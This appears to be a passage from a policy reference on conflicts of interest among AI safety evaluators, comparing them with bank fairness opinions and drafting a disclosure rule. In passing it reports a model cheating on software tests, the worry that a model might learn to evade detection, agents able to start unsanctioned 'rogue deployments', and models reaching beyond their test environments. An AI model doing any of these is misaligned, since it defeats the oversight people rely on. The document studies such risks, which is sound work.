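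METR may be unusual, though. It is well known and takes no fees from developers, and people would notice if one of them dropped it. If a small firm lost its main client after an unwelcome report, a confidentiality agreement might keep it from explaining why. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

Refusing fees doesn't remove the implicit contingency, because access and credits have value too. Beth Barnes of METR wrote in an older fundraising appeal that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Her examples included free model access and donations from individual employees of AI companies. METR has since stopped accepting such donations.

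### Where the evaluator's interest can act

A bank's bias can affect a fairness opinion only through the valuation behind its yes-or-no conclusion. An evaluator makes more choices than a bank does and can favour its client a little in each one, perhaps without noticing.

An evaluation starts with a choice of risks, which developers largely control, as Kalkar and colleagues write. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that a developer may also commission a review when it expects a good result. An evaluator that wants more work has a reason to accept a scope the developer is comfortable with instead of pressing for a more awkward one. A fixed deadline can also discourage it from pursuing an unexpected problem that would delay the planned work.

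The evaluator then decides how much effort, and how large a token budget, to devote to drawing out the model's abilities. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each week of searching has a 30% chance of revealing it. An evaluator that stops after one week has a 70% chance of missing the flaw. After four weeks, that chance falls to 24% (0.7⁴). In either case, an evaluator that missed the flaw could honestly report that it had found no such flaw. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and sometimes get only days, so a short search need not look suspicious.

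The same result might make a model look safe next to a rival and alarming next to its predecessor. Buck, who posts under that name and works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains that easy comparisons between companies put more pressure on them to behave well, but also discourage them from sharing private information, because it might put them in last place. An evaluator that needs such information therefore has a legitimate reason to avoid rankings as well as a self-interested one.

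The choice of which results to compare also matters. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will average about two standard deviations above their true level. A developer that publishes only that score will make its model look better than it is, even if the site counts every vote correctly.

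The evaluator can also choose how to word its findings. In the summary of its Anthropic review, METR said both that it agreed the risk was very low and that Anthropic had not shown this. Each statement was accurate on its own, so an evaluator eager to please Anthropic could have led with the first and left the second for an appendix.

GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour could also be read in more than one way. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. The argument is reasonable, but an evaluator could easily present the same observation as good or bad news.

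An evaluator must also decide how to treat missing information. If a developer won't explain its security, the evaluator can assume the worst or make its best guess. Buck points out that a best guess rewards companies with something to hide, while assuming the worst makes the rating easier to dismiss. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored AI companies, initially gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then considered the scores less credible. An evaluator that wants their cooperation has a reason to make its best guess instead.

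The final choice is what to leave out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives the example of a near miss, an incident that caused no harm but revealed an important weakness. A developer may press the evaluator to omit it because nothing happened. Readers cannot notice the omission unless they already know about the incident.

### METR's account of its own relationships

METR's Frontier Risk Report, from its pilot with four developers, shows how relationships with developers can affect an evaluation without any payment. METR acknowledged that its relationships with the companies had affected how it handled redactions, unflattering claims and comparisons.

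METR's relationships with the companies influenced the work from the design stage. METR let companies withdraw without public notice, partly to preserve those relationships. Readers know that four companies finished, but they wouldn't know if a fifth had started and withdrawn. Buck says the report was deliberately made very hard to use for comparing companies.

METR did not think this had distorted its conclusions. It stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to those conclusions. But the companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark each removal.

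A careful author might have cut the unflattering claims anyway, since METR considered them weak and marginal. The cuts are a concern if flattering claims did not have to meet the same standard. If a draft had ten marginal claims in a company's favour and ten against it, and the evaluator cut six of the unfavourable ones, ten favourable claims and four unfavourable ones would remain. Each might be true, but readers would get a more favourable impression of the company than the full draft would have given them.

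METR's main finding was unfavourable to the companies. It concluded that their agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust against attempts to stop them. Concern for its relationships evidently did not prevent METR from publishing this. But the finding covered the industry as a whole, so it harmed each company less than an equally serious finding about that company alone would have. The influence METR describes seems more likely to have softened what it said about individual companies than to have reversed its general conclusion.

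Readers cannot test this because they cannot see what METR removed. Buck uses "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as criticism, to describe reports whose conclusions depend on facts they do not state. The practice lets an evaluator use a developer's secrets without revealing them, but readers must trust the evaluator's judgment about what matters.

METR's reports on individual companies came with tighter formal restrictions. Anthropic could have vetoed the May review but made no redactions. OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol's risks that relied on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions or tone, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

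### Which way the bias would run

A reader who learns that a bank stands to earn a large success fee knows to be more sceptical of a favourable opinion. With an evaluator, it is often unclear which way the incentives would bias the findings.

Developers sometimes want high scores, because high scores help sell models, as FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena illustrate. Some abilities are both attractive to customers and dangerous. A time horizon of 270 hours would be impressive in an advertisement for a coding assistant, but it would also make it harder to argue that the model could not automate AI research. An evaluator that wanted to please the developer would have to know whether the company cared more about sales or about the safety argument.

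Evaluators also have audiences besides the developer. When METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, The Decoder ran the headline *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* and called the cheating the evaluation's key finding. METR's more reassuring view of OpenAI's monitoring would have made a less striking headline. An evaluator that depends on publicity could learn that alarming findings get more attention.

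Donors may respond similarly. METR's donation page lists the Frontier Risk Report among the work donors have made possible, and METR announced in August 2026 that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months. This doesn't show that alarming results brought in the money. The same page features an experiment in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, a somewhat disappointing result for anyone expecting AI to speed up research. Some donors may value accurate measurement itself.

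If a harsh report in the invented case also raised the chance of a $1 million donation by 40 percentage points, the expected gain of $400,000 would cancel the first year's expected loss from offending the developer. The report could still be biased, because the two incentives could affect different parts of it. The evaluator might please donors with a frightening summary of the industry's risks and please the developer by avoiding criticism of it. An honest evaluator might also write such a report if the evidence supported it.

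Because the incentives can conflict, readers would need to know who else supports the evaluator as well as what the developer pays. Even then, they might not be able to tell which influence was stronger.

### Results that are close to yes or no

The contrast with mergers has limits, because some evaluations do produce something like a single outcome, and a success fee would be easy to write for them.

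Safety thresholds are the clearest case of an outcome that a fee could depend on. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A developer could easily specify a bonus for that finding. It could also tie payment to the model's release, which would closely resemble a banker's success fee. Audits can also produce a single verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of an audit concluding that the developer followed its own release procedure. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an Illinois law will require independent annual audits of large developers from 2028, so evaluators may reach more such verdicts. Banning contingent pay would accomplish much more in these evaluations than in an open-ended investigation.

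Even a simple verdict can depend on many discretionary choices. Anthropic based its judgment that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

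Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic was expected to correct its statement. METR also thought following up only with people who had given worrying answers could bias the result, though it had no reason to believe Anthropic had pressed them hard. The yes-or-no finding about the threshold therefore came partly from the choice of answer options and from private conversations.

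Fairness opinions have the same structure. Goldman's analyses of Electronic Arts produced several wide ranges of value, which its opinion reduced to one word by calling $210 a share "fair". The lessons from deal advisers apply most directly when an evaluator must give a verdict, because that is when evaluations most resemble fairness opinions.

The implicit contingency is probably also greatest near a threshold. The evaluator's discretion matters less if a model is clearly safe or clearly dangerous by the developer's own standard. In a close case, one scoring decision might lead to new safeguards or delay a release worth far more than the evaluator's fee. If a policy set the limit at a time horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it by METR's usual method and above it by either alternative. The developer would then care a great deal about which method its evaluator used, and so would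 an evaluator hoping to work for the developer again.

### No vote, and sometimes no release

Shareholders learn about a bank's fee in time to vote against the merger. A developer usually publishes the system card when it releases the model, so a reader who finds a conflict of interest in the card finds it after the developer has decided to release. Customers can still choose another product, insurers can raise their prices and officials can investigate, but none of them has a formal vote on the release.

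The people a model affects also don't share a single interest the way shareholders do. A hospital may want a more capable model for medical research, while its neighbours worry about the information about pathogens that the same model can provide. An evaluator cannot settle this disagreement by measuring the model more accurately, so a finding that the model is "safe enough" involves a judgment about whose risks and benefits count.

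Some of the most important evaluations may not involve a release. METR intended its Frontier Risk Report as the first of a periodic series, independent of product launches, and the agents it studied were already in use inside the four companies. An assessment like this has no closing date on which a success fee could fall due, and no deadline for telling the public who paid the evaluator.

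## What AI standards and laws now ask evaluators to disclose

AEF-1, a voluntary standard written by evaluators, is the text that most resembles Rule 5150. The laws and codes that now cover advanced AI in Europe, California and New York place their duties on developers, and none of them requires anyone to publish what an evaluator was paid. The White House has persuaded six companies to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, under an accord that calls for the auditors to be independent but doesn't define independence.

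### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association, intends its AEF-1 standard to set the conditions an evaluation must meet to be called independent. Three of these conditions concern the evaluator's interests. The evaluator may not accept pay that depends on the results, the developer may have only limited control over the work, and the evaluator must disclose its conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

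*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, citing the forum, describes a similar minimum. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developers they assess and payments "or other rewards" that depend on the outcome.

A ban on contingent pay is stricter than Rule 5150, which lets a bank keep its success fee as long as it discloses the fee. Extending the ban to other rewards makes it stricter still. If a developer promised early access to its next model in return for a mild report, the evaluator would break the standard even if it received no money. The ban is much harder to apply when nobody promises anything and the evaluator merely expects to lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

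Disclosure of financial dependence helps with that case. The hypothetical evaluator that earned 40% of its revenue from one developer could truthfully deny having contingent pay, but it could hardly deny being financially dependent. FINRA doesn't ask a bank how important a client is to its business, so on this point readers would learn more from AEF-1 disclosures than shareholders learn from those under Rule 5150.

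An evaluator may need the developer's help to comply. OpenAI's sample contract terms give OpenAI approval over publication and keep the agreement confidential, which is hard to reconcile with full editorial control and open disclosure. An evaluator that wants to follow AEF-1 would therefore have to negotiate exceptions before signing, when it knows least about what it will find and may badly want the work.

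AEF-1 is voluntary, and no regulator can fine an evaluator for breaking it. The evaluator risks at most its reputation and perhaps its standing with other members of the forum. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a breach. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* assessed a set of evaluation projects against AEF-1 without access to their contracts, so it had to judge independence from public information. It warns that something may have happened even if a project's documents do not record it. A report with no conflicts section could come from an evaluator with no conflicts or from one that left them out.

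### METR's conflict-of-interest policy

METR, which contributed to AEF-1, also commits in its own policy to mitigate conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

This is sensible for small matters. If a researcher owns shares in a developer and METR keeps that researcher off the project, readers lose little by not hearing about it. But METR decides when it has done enough to manage a conflict, and two careful organisations could treat the same conflict differently, one considering it solved and the other reporting it. By contrast, Rule 5150 requires a bank to disclose a material paid relationship however well it has managed the conflict.

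METR refuses cash from AI companies, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves some that are harder to manage. METR needs people who understand the latest safety research, and Beth Barnes has written that it competes for them directly with the companies it assesses. Some of these people may later want to work for those companies. An evaluator could require a waiting period before staff move to a developer they have assessed, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that this restricts careers and makes recruiting harder. Because few people have the relevant skills, the paper expects evaluators to rely heavily on disclosing and managing such conflicts.

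METR's policy binds only METR, and outsiders cannot enforce it. Readers can still hold METR to its published promise, and METR's account of how its relationships affected the Frontier Risk Report shows that it is willing to disclose unflattering things about itself.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as the risk that a model helps someone build biological weapons. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Developers that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

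A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must have independent external evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own testing. It can skip the outside tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and failed to find one. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds no evaluator must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

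To qualify under the Code, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, technical skill and good information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. None of these qualifications concerns money, so any limit on financial ties has to come from the separate requirement that the evaluator be independent. An ordinary fee seems compatible with independence, but an evaluator that got most of its income from one developer would be hard to call independent.

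The developer must then give the EU's AI Office a Model Report that includes any available reports from the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explains why the developer chose them, based on the list of qualifications. If it used no outside evaluators, it must explain which exception applied. Item 1015 similarly requires a company to describe its adviser's qualifications and how it chose the adviser. It also requires the company to disclose the amount of the adviser's pay, which the Code does not require for evaluators.

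The public sees less of the Model Report than the AI Office does. Signatories publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information, which a developer might argue includes what it paid for testing.

The Code does more to address in-kind support. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and publish criteria for judging applications. This makes it harder for a developer to use free access as a favour. But the developer still decides which applicants get access, so an evaluator that has annoyed it may worry about its next application.

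### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its full requirements apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover how the company uses third parties to assess those risks and judge whether its safeguards work.

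When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The law does not define "third-party evaluator", and it does not require the company to name the evaluators, describe their contracts or disclose their pay. A company could probably comply with a sentence such as "Two outside organisations tested the model's ability to assist cyberattacks." Readers would not learn whether those organisations were nonprofits that refuse developers' money or consultants that depend on it.

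California also does not require the company to use outside evaluators, so a company that used none can report that. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. From January 2027, it will require large developers to publish a framework and transparency reports, including the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. It also doesn't require them to disclose what those evaluators are paid. The amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

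| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that signed the safety chapter | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Main reader | The AI Office | The public | The public |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Not required | Not required |
| What the developer reports about evaluators | Why it chose them, and their available reports | The extent of their involvement | The extent of their involvement |
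| Evaluator's pay | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of the three state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, requires evaluators themselves to disclose anything. An evaluator could therefore have a large contract with the developer and not disclose it without breaking any of them. Illinois does require large developers to get independent annual audits from 2028, which California and New York do not.

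Two general provisions in California's law might still cover an evaluator's conflicts. The first forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. If a company's report described a test as independent, and the evaluator turned out to earn half its income from that company, the state could argue that the description was misleading, roughly as Delaware's courts object to half-disclosed conflicts. The company would reply that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which the law accepts as a defence. The state might well lose, because it would have no definition of an independent evaluator to cite.

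The second lets the state fine a company for failing to follow its own framework. If a company's framework promised that no evaluator would receive contingent pay, or that the company would publish every evaluator's fee, the state could fine the company for breaking that promise. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise against making it.

Only California's attorney general can bring these cases. Atheros's shareholders could go to court themselves and get the missing facts before they voted. People who rely on a system card have no comparable right under SB 53, and a fine would normally come after the model's release.

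### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's name for AI. Several of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had got into outside computer systems without permission, or had reached beyond their test environments, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The accord is a page long, plus signatures, and it asks each company to set up four layers of control:

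- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The third layer requires the company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", as reproduced in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The clause uses "independent" twice without defining it. It does not specify who pays the auditor, how much, or whether the pay can depend on the findings. The company picks its own partner. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that regulators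 make developers pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator.

The SEC's rules already set out which financial, employment and business relationships impair the independence of accountants who audit a listed company's financial statements. Those rules do not apply to someone checking whether an AI model is safe, and the accord does not incorporate them.

The phrase "operating as intended" also narrows the auditor's job. Suppose a company decides that its monitoring system should check 1% of its AI agents' activity for attempts to break into other computers. If an auditor confirms that the system checks 1%, the company passes. The public probably cares whether 1% is enough. An auditor could raise that question, but the accord does not require it.

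An audit of this kind produces a nearly yes-or-no answer, so a ban on contingent pay would help a lot, but the accord doesn't include one. OpenAI's general policy against such pay would presumably cover its own auditor.

The auditor's findings go to the board committee, much as banks in a buyout report to the independent committee. This safeguards against managers who would like to bury the findings. In the Inovalon case, though, the banks' conflicts were disclosed only to the committee. None of the four layers requires the board to tell the public what it learns about the auditor or its findings.

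The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC. They agreed that by December 31 each would set up an internal safety team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By then they must also announce how and when they will put technical safety controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they must set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

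The deadline for hiring an auditor is awkward because it falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor will presumably check. If the company and auditor agree the scope and fee first, the company will know what the audit covers when it finishes writing its standards. An auditor that later thinks the standards are too weak would be criticising a client's new work in the first weeks of the engagement.

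The December statement also changed the auditor's job from assessing whether controls work, as described in September, to "monitor[ing] model safety". Monitoring suggests continuing work, and an auditor on a continuing contract has more future income to lose than one hired for a single review. The verb "hire" suggests that the White House expects the companies to pay.

The companies had four weeks to find an auditor before the deadline. Only a few organisations specialise in this work, and two of the best known, METR and AVERI, do not accept money from developers. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an evaluator it already uses, or a large accounting or cybersecurity firm that already sells it other services. None of the December commitments requires a company to name its auditor, disclose the fee or publish the report.

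Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then receive no findings for a year.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalty and creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as deliberately light-touch self-regulation, with a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". Public pressure may still have some effect, since the president announced the promises and a company that hired no auditor would be easy to spot. It would be much harder to tell whether a company had hired a weak or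 dependent auditor.

### The response from audit firms

Some of the sharpest criticism of the accord has come from people who sell audits, including the chief executive of Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that also offers accredited assurance for AI. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) argues that the accord leaves a critical gap because it does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. So two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

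Desai's main example is a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, issues a favourable report and turns out to have helped design the controls it was checking. The firm has a conflict whatever its fee, because it is assessing its own work. The same conflict could easily arise under the accord, whose auditors are supposed to check developers' monitoring. If a company that buys Apollo Research's monitoring tools also hired Apollo as its auditor, Apollo would be judging its own product.

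She wants assessors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before they start work, document how they manage conflicts and submit to independent quality review. She also wants reports to state what the assessor examined and left out. She is encouraged by a joint service from the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, and the AI Underwriting Company. It combines SOC 2, a widely used examination of how a company protects data, with a certification that involves quarterly testing of AI agents. The AI Underwriting Company is the insurer that donated to AVERI, so this service also involves financial interests.

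Patrick Sullivan, a vice president at the audit firm A-LIGN, made a related argument in his 2026 Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living*. The full title adds that the accord "needs rules for people like me". According to the article's summary, a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. A-LIGN's staff profile *Patrick Sullivan* lists SOC 2 among the firm's services.

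The worry about undercutting is reasonable. A company could say it had hired an independent auditor whether it paid $2 million for six months of testing or $200,000 for a three-week review of documents. A company that only wanted to keep its promise would choose the cheaper option. Careful firms would then lose business or do less thorough work to match the price.

Both executives would gain commercially from the rules they favour. Requirements for qualifications and accreditation tend to help firms that already have them, and could shut out a small research group that is better at finding dangerous behaviour in a model. Desai concedes part of this, writing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each bring something the other lacks and that neither is automatically qualified to assess everything. The executives are still right about the gap, which readers can confirm in the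 accord's single clause on auditors.

The signatories may fill the gap themselves, because they also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. If those standards come to cover auditors, the audited companies will decide what makes an auditor independent of them. FINRA is also an industry body, but it had to answer public comments and then get the SEC's approval for its fairness opinion rule.

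## A disclosure rule for evaluators, adapted clause by clause

Rule 5150 is short enough to adapt one clause at a time. The draft rule below was written for this reference, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it, but others have proposed most of its parts. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for public registers of auditors' conflicts, standard contract terms and mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting template that includes, among many other items, how the developer chose its evaluators and who paid them.

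Staufer and colleagues also checked what evaluators and developers were already disclosing. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on nine features, from 0 (no information) to 2 (full information). The feature covering selection and pay had the lowest average score, 0.15. All seven reports from Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AISI scored zero on it. METR has since published fuller statements, and several duties in the draft copy what it now does voluntarily.

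| Rule 5150 | Counterpart for an evaluator | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Applies if the bank has reason to know that public shareholders will see the opinion | Applies if the evaluator has reason to know that the developer will publish or cite its findings | Little |
| (a)(1) Pay that depends on closing | Pay, credits, access or renewal that depends on the results, the release, its timing or acceptance of the report | Several conditions replace one |
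| (a)(2) Other significant payments that depend on closing | Other work or sales that begin only if the developer releases the model | Little |
| (a)(3) Material relationships, past two years and planned | Cash and in-kind support, share of revenue, equity, staff moves and planned work | Adds amounts and ties to rivals |
| (a)(4) Whether the bank verified the client's information | Which of the developer's claims the evaluator checked and which it took on trust | No blanket disclaimer |
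| (a)(5) Whether a fairness committee approved the opinion | Whether someone outside the engagement reviewed the report | An outside reviewer can replace a committee |
| (a)(6) Whether the opinion covers insiders' pay | None | Dropped |
| (b) Written procedures | Written procedures for review and conflicts | The evaluator publishes them |
| None | Who set the scope and what it excluded | New |
| None | What access the developer refused | New |
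| None | Who could edit or block the report, and what they changed | New |
| None | Which planned tests the evaluator dropped | New |
| None | Which model version the evaluator tested | New |

### Pay with conditions attached

An evaluator's pay can depend on several events. AEF-1 already forbids rewards that depend on the results, so many evaluators will truthfully report none of these, but other conditions on pay are easier to overlook.

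Suppose a contract pays $300,000, plus $60,000 if the evaluator delivers its report before the launch date. The bonus doesn't depend on how harsh the report is, but an evaluator that finds a strange result in the last week could lose $60,000 by investigating it. A clause that withholds the last instalment until the developer accepts the report is worse, because the developer can delay acceptance while it argues about the wording.

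Clause (a)(2) covers payments outside the main fee, which can also depend on the release. An evaluator would have an interest in the release if, for example, it had a contract to monitor the model afterward or sold software that the developer would use with the model.

Although a disclosure statement can't cover every hope of future work, an evaluator can list the facts behind such hopes, such as when its contract ends, any option to renew it and any proposal the developer is considering. FINRA's "mutually understood" test for banks would let an evaluator leave out a bid that the developer hadn't yet answered.

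### Relationships with the developer and its rivals

The clause on material relationships needs the most change. FINRA let banks disclose these relationships without stating the amounts involved. If evaluators could do the same, an evaluator that earned 2% of its income from the developer and one that earned 40% could publish identical statements. The draft requires evaluators to disclose what share of their revenue came from the developer over the past two years, as well as the cash and in-kind support for this evaluation.

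This clause doesn't limit the share of an evaluator's revenue that can come from one developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit firms avoid relying heavily on one client, but suggests that the 10% and 15% benchmarks from other professions may be too strict for a field with so few clients. A few years of published figures would make it easier to choose a limit.

The share of an evaluator's revenue that comes from the developer doesn't include free use of models. An evaluator that takes no cash would report 0% even if it couldn't work without the developer's credits, so the draft requires it to report credits separately, in tokens and at the public price. For an unreleased model, it can use the price of the developer's most similar product. The token count is also relevant to the quality of the test, as the AISI's cyberattack experiment showed.

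*IBIB* (2026), a comparison of eleven business AI systems, shows how precise such a statement can be. It discloses that all its authors work for Iterate.ai and that the company competes with several of the vendors they ranked. It also reports that Iterate.ai paid the full cost of running the models, $245.99, and that no vendor supplied credits, discounts or early access.

Staff moves need a clearer rule than AEF-1 provides. Its checklist covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this misses people who have just left a developer or may soon join one. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer on simultaneous employment was still "No" because the question didn't cover such talks.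 METR doesn't seem to have hidden them, since Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures.

The draft covers jobs, consulting and discussions about future jobs over the past two years. The scientific journal PNAS uses a four-year period for competing interests. Two years is probably enough if staff must also disclose any shares they still own in the developer, whenever they acquired them. They can leave out holdings through diversified funds.

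Ties to a developer's rivals matter too, because a rival may benefit from a harsh report. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake, but the standard does not expressly bar a rival from controlling an evaluator.

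According to Bak-Coleman, two American heart associations treat a tie to the maker of a competing drug as relevant when they write guidelines. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. The draft rule also counts ties to rivals, but it requires only disclosure.

Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1 for letting donors' stakes in AI companies go undisclosed. Under the draft, an evaluator would name any donor providing more than a tenth of its income and say whether, as far as it knows, the donor owns part of a developer.

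Personal ties are harder to list. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges observes that accountants would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. The draft rule covers household members, close relatives and shared offices. Making evaluators list their friends would be intrusive, and nobody could check the answers, so a general statement like METR's is probably the best available disclosure of friendships.

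### What the evaluator checked, and who checked its work

The draft would require an evaluator to list the developer's claims and mark each as checked or taken on trust. To keep the list short, it would include only claims that would change the evaluator's conclusion if they were false. The evaluator couldn't simply state that it verified nothing, as banks commonly do, because checking the developer's claims is much of what readers want from an evaluator.

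Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show why evaluators should disclose what evidence they relied on. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that they had relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and that their review was "relatively lightweight". About two weeks later, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had also shared extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader told only that METR had reviewed each section would not know that the second review drew on much more evidence.

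The fairness committee clause is easy to adapt. The evaluator would disclose whether someone who had not worked on the evaluation reviewed the report, and whether that person saw the evidence left out of the public version. Only four of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined mentioned any peer review or quality check before publication.

A firm with five employees may have no suitable reviewer and could ask another evaluator, though the two may already have ties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, found the same names recurring across the field. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. The draft rule would require the evaluator to disclose such ties.

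Paragraph (b), on written procedures, needs one added requirement, that evaluators publish their procedures. No equivalent of FINRA exists to enforce them, so others should be able to compare the procedures with what the evaluators did.

Insider pay has no close counterpart in AI evaluation. A merger pays both executives and shareholders, so a generous payment to the chief executive may have reduced the price shareholders receive. A model release does not split a sum of money between the developer's managers and the public. Managers may receive a launch bonus, but that affects the developer's judgment rather than the evaluator's, and the evaluator would know little about it. Pay matters more when employees supply the evidence. An evaluator that relies on a staff survey, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6, should disclose whether the respondents own shares in the company.

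### Duties that a merger does not need

Because an evaluation involves many choices that readers can't see, the draft adds five duties.

**Scope.** The evaluator would disclose who chose the risks it examined and what they left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving the reason for each exclusion, such as limited resources or refused access. It accepts that some details of the scope will be too sensitive to publish, but argues that readers need to know who did the work, when, why and how. Kalkar and colleagues want the record to explain how each exclusion limits the conclusion. For instance, an evaluator that did not examine training could state that it cannot tell whether training caused the behaviour it found.

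**Refused access.** The evaluator would list what it asked for and did not receive, or received too late to use, and state how much time and computing power it had. Only seven of the reports in Staufer and colleagues' sample described the resources available. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a developer refuses access without a good reason.

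A list of refusals would also help readers check developers' promises. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators working within the company the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors but judged that they fell short of the pledge. If the assessors listed the requests that OpenAI refused, readers could see how far OpenAI was from keeping the pledge.

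**Editing and blocking.** Readers need to know what power the developer had over the report and how it used that power. In October 2026 Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led to only minor changes.

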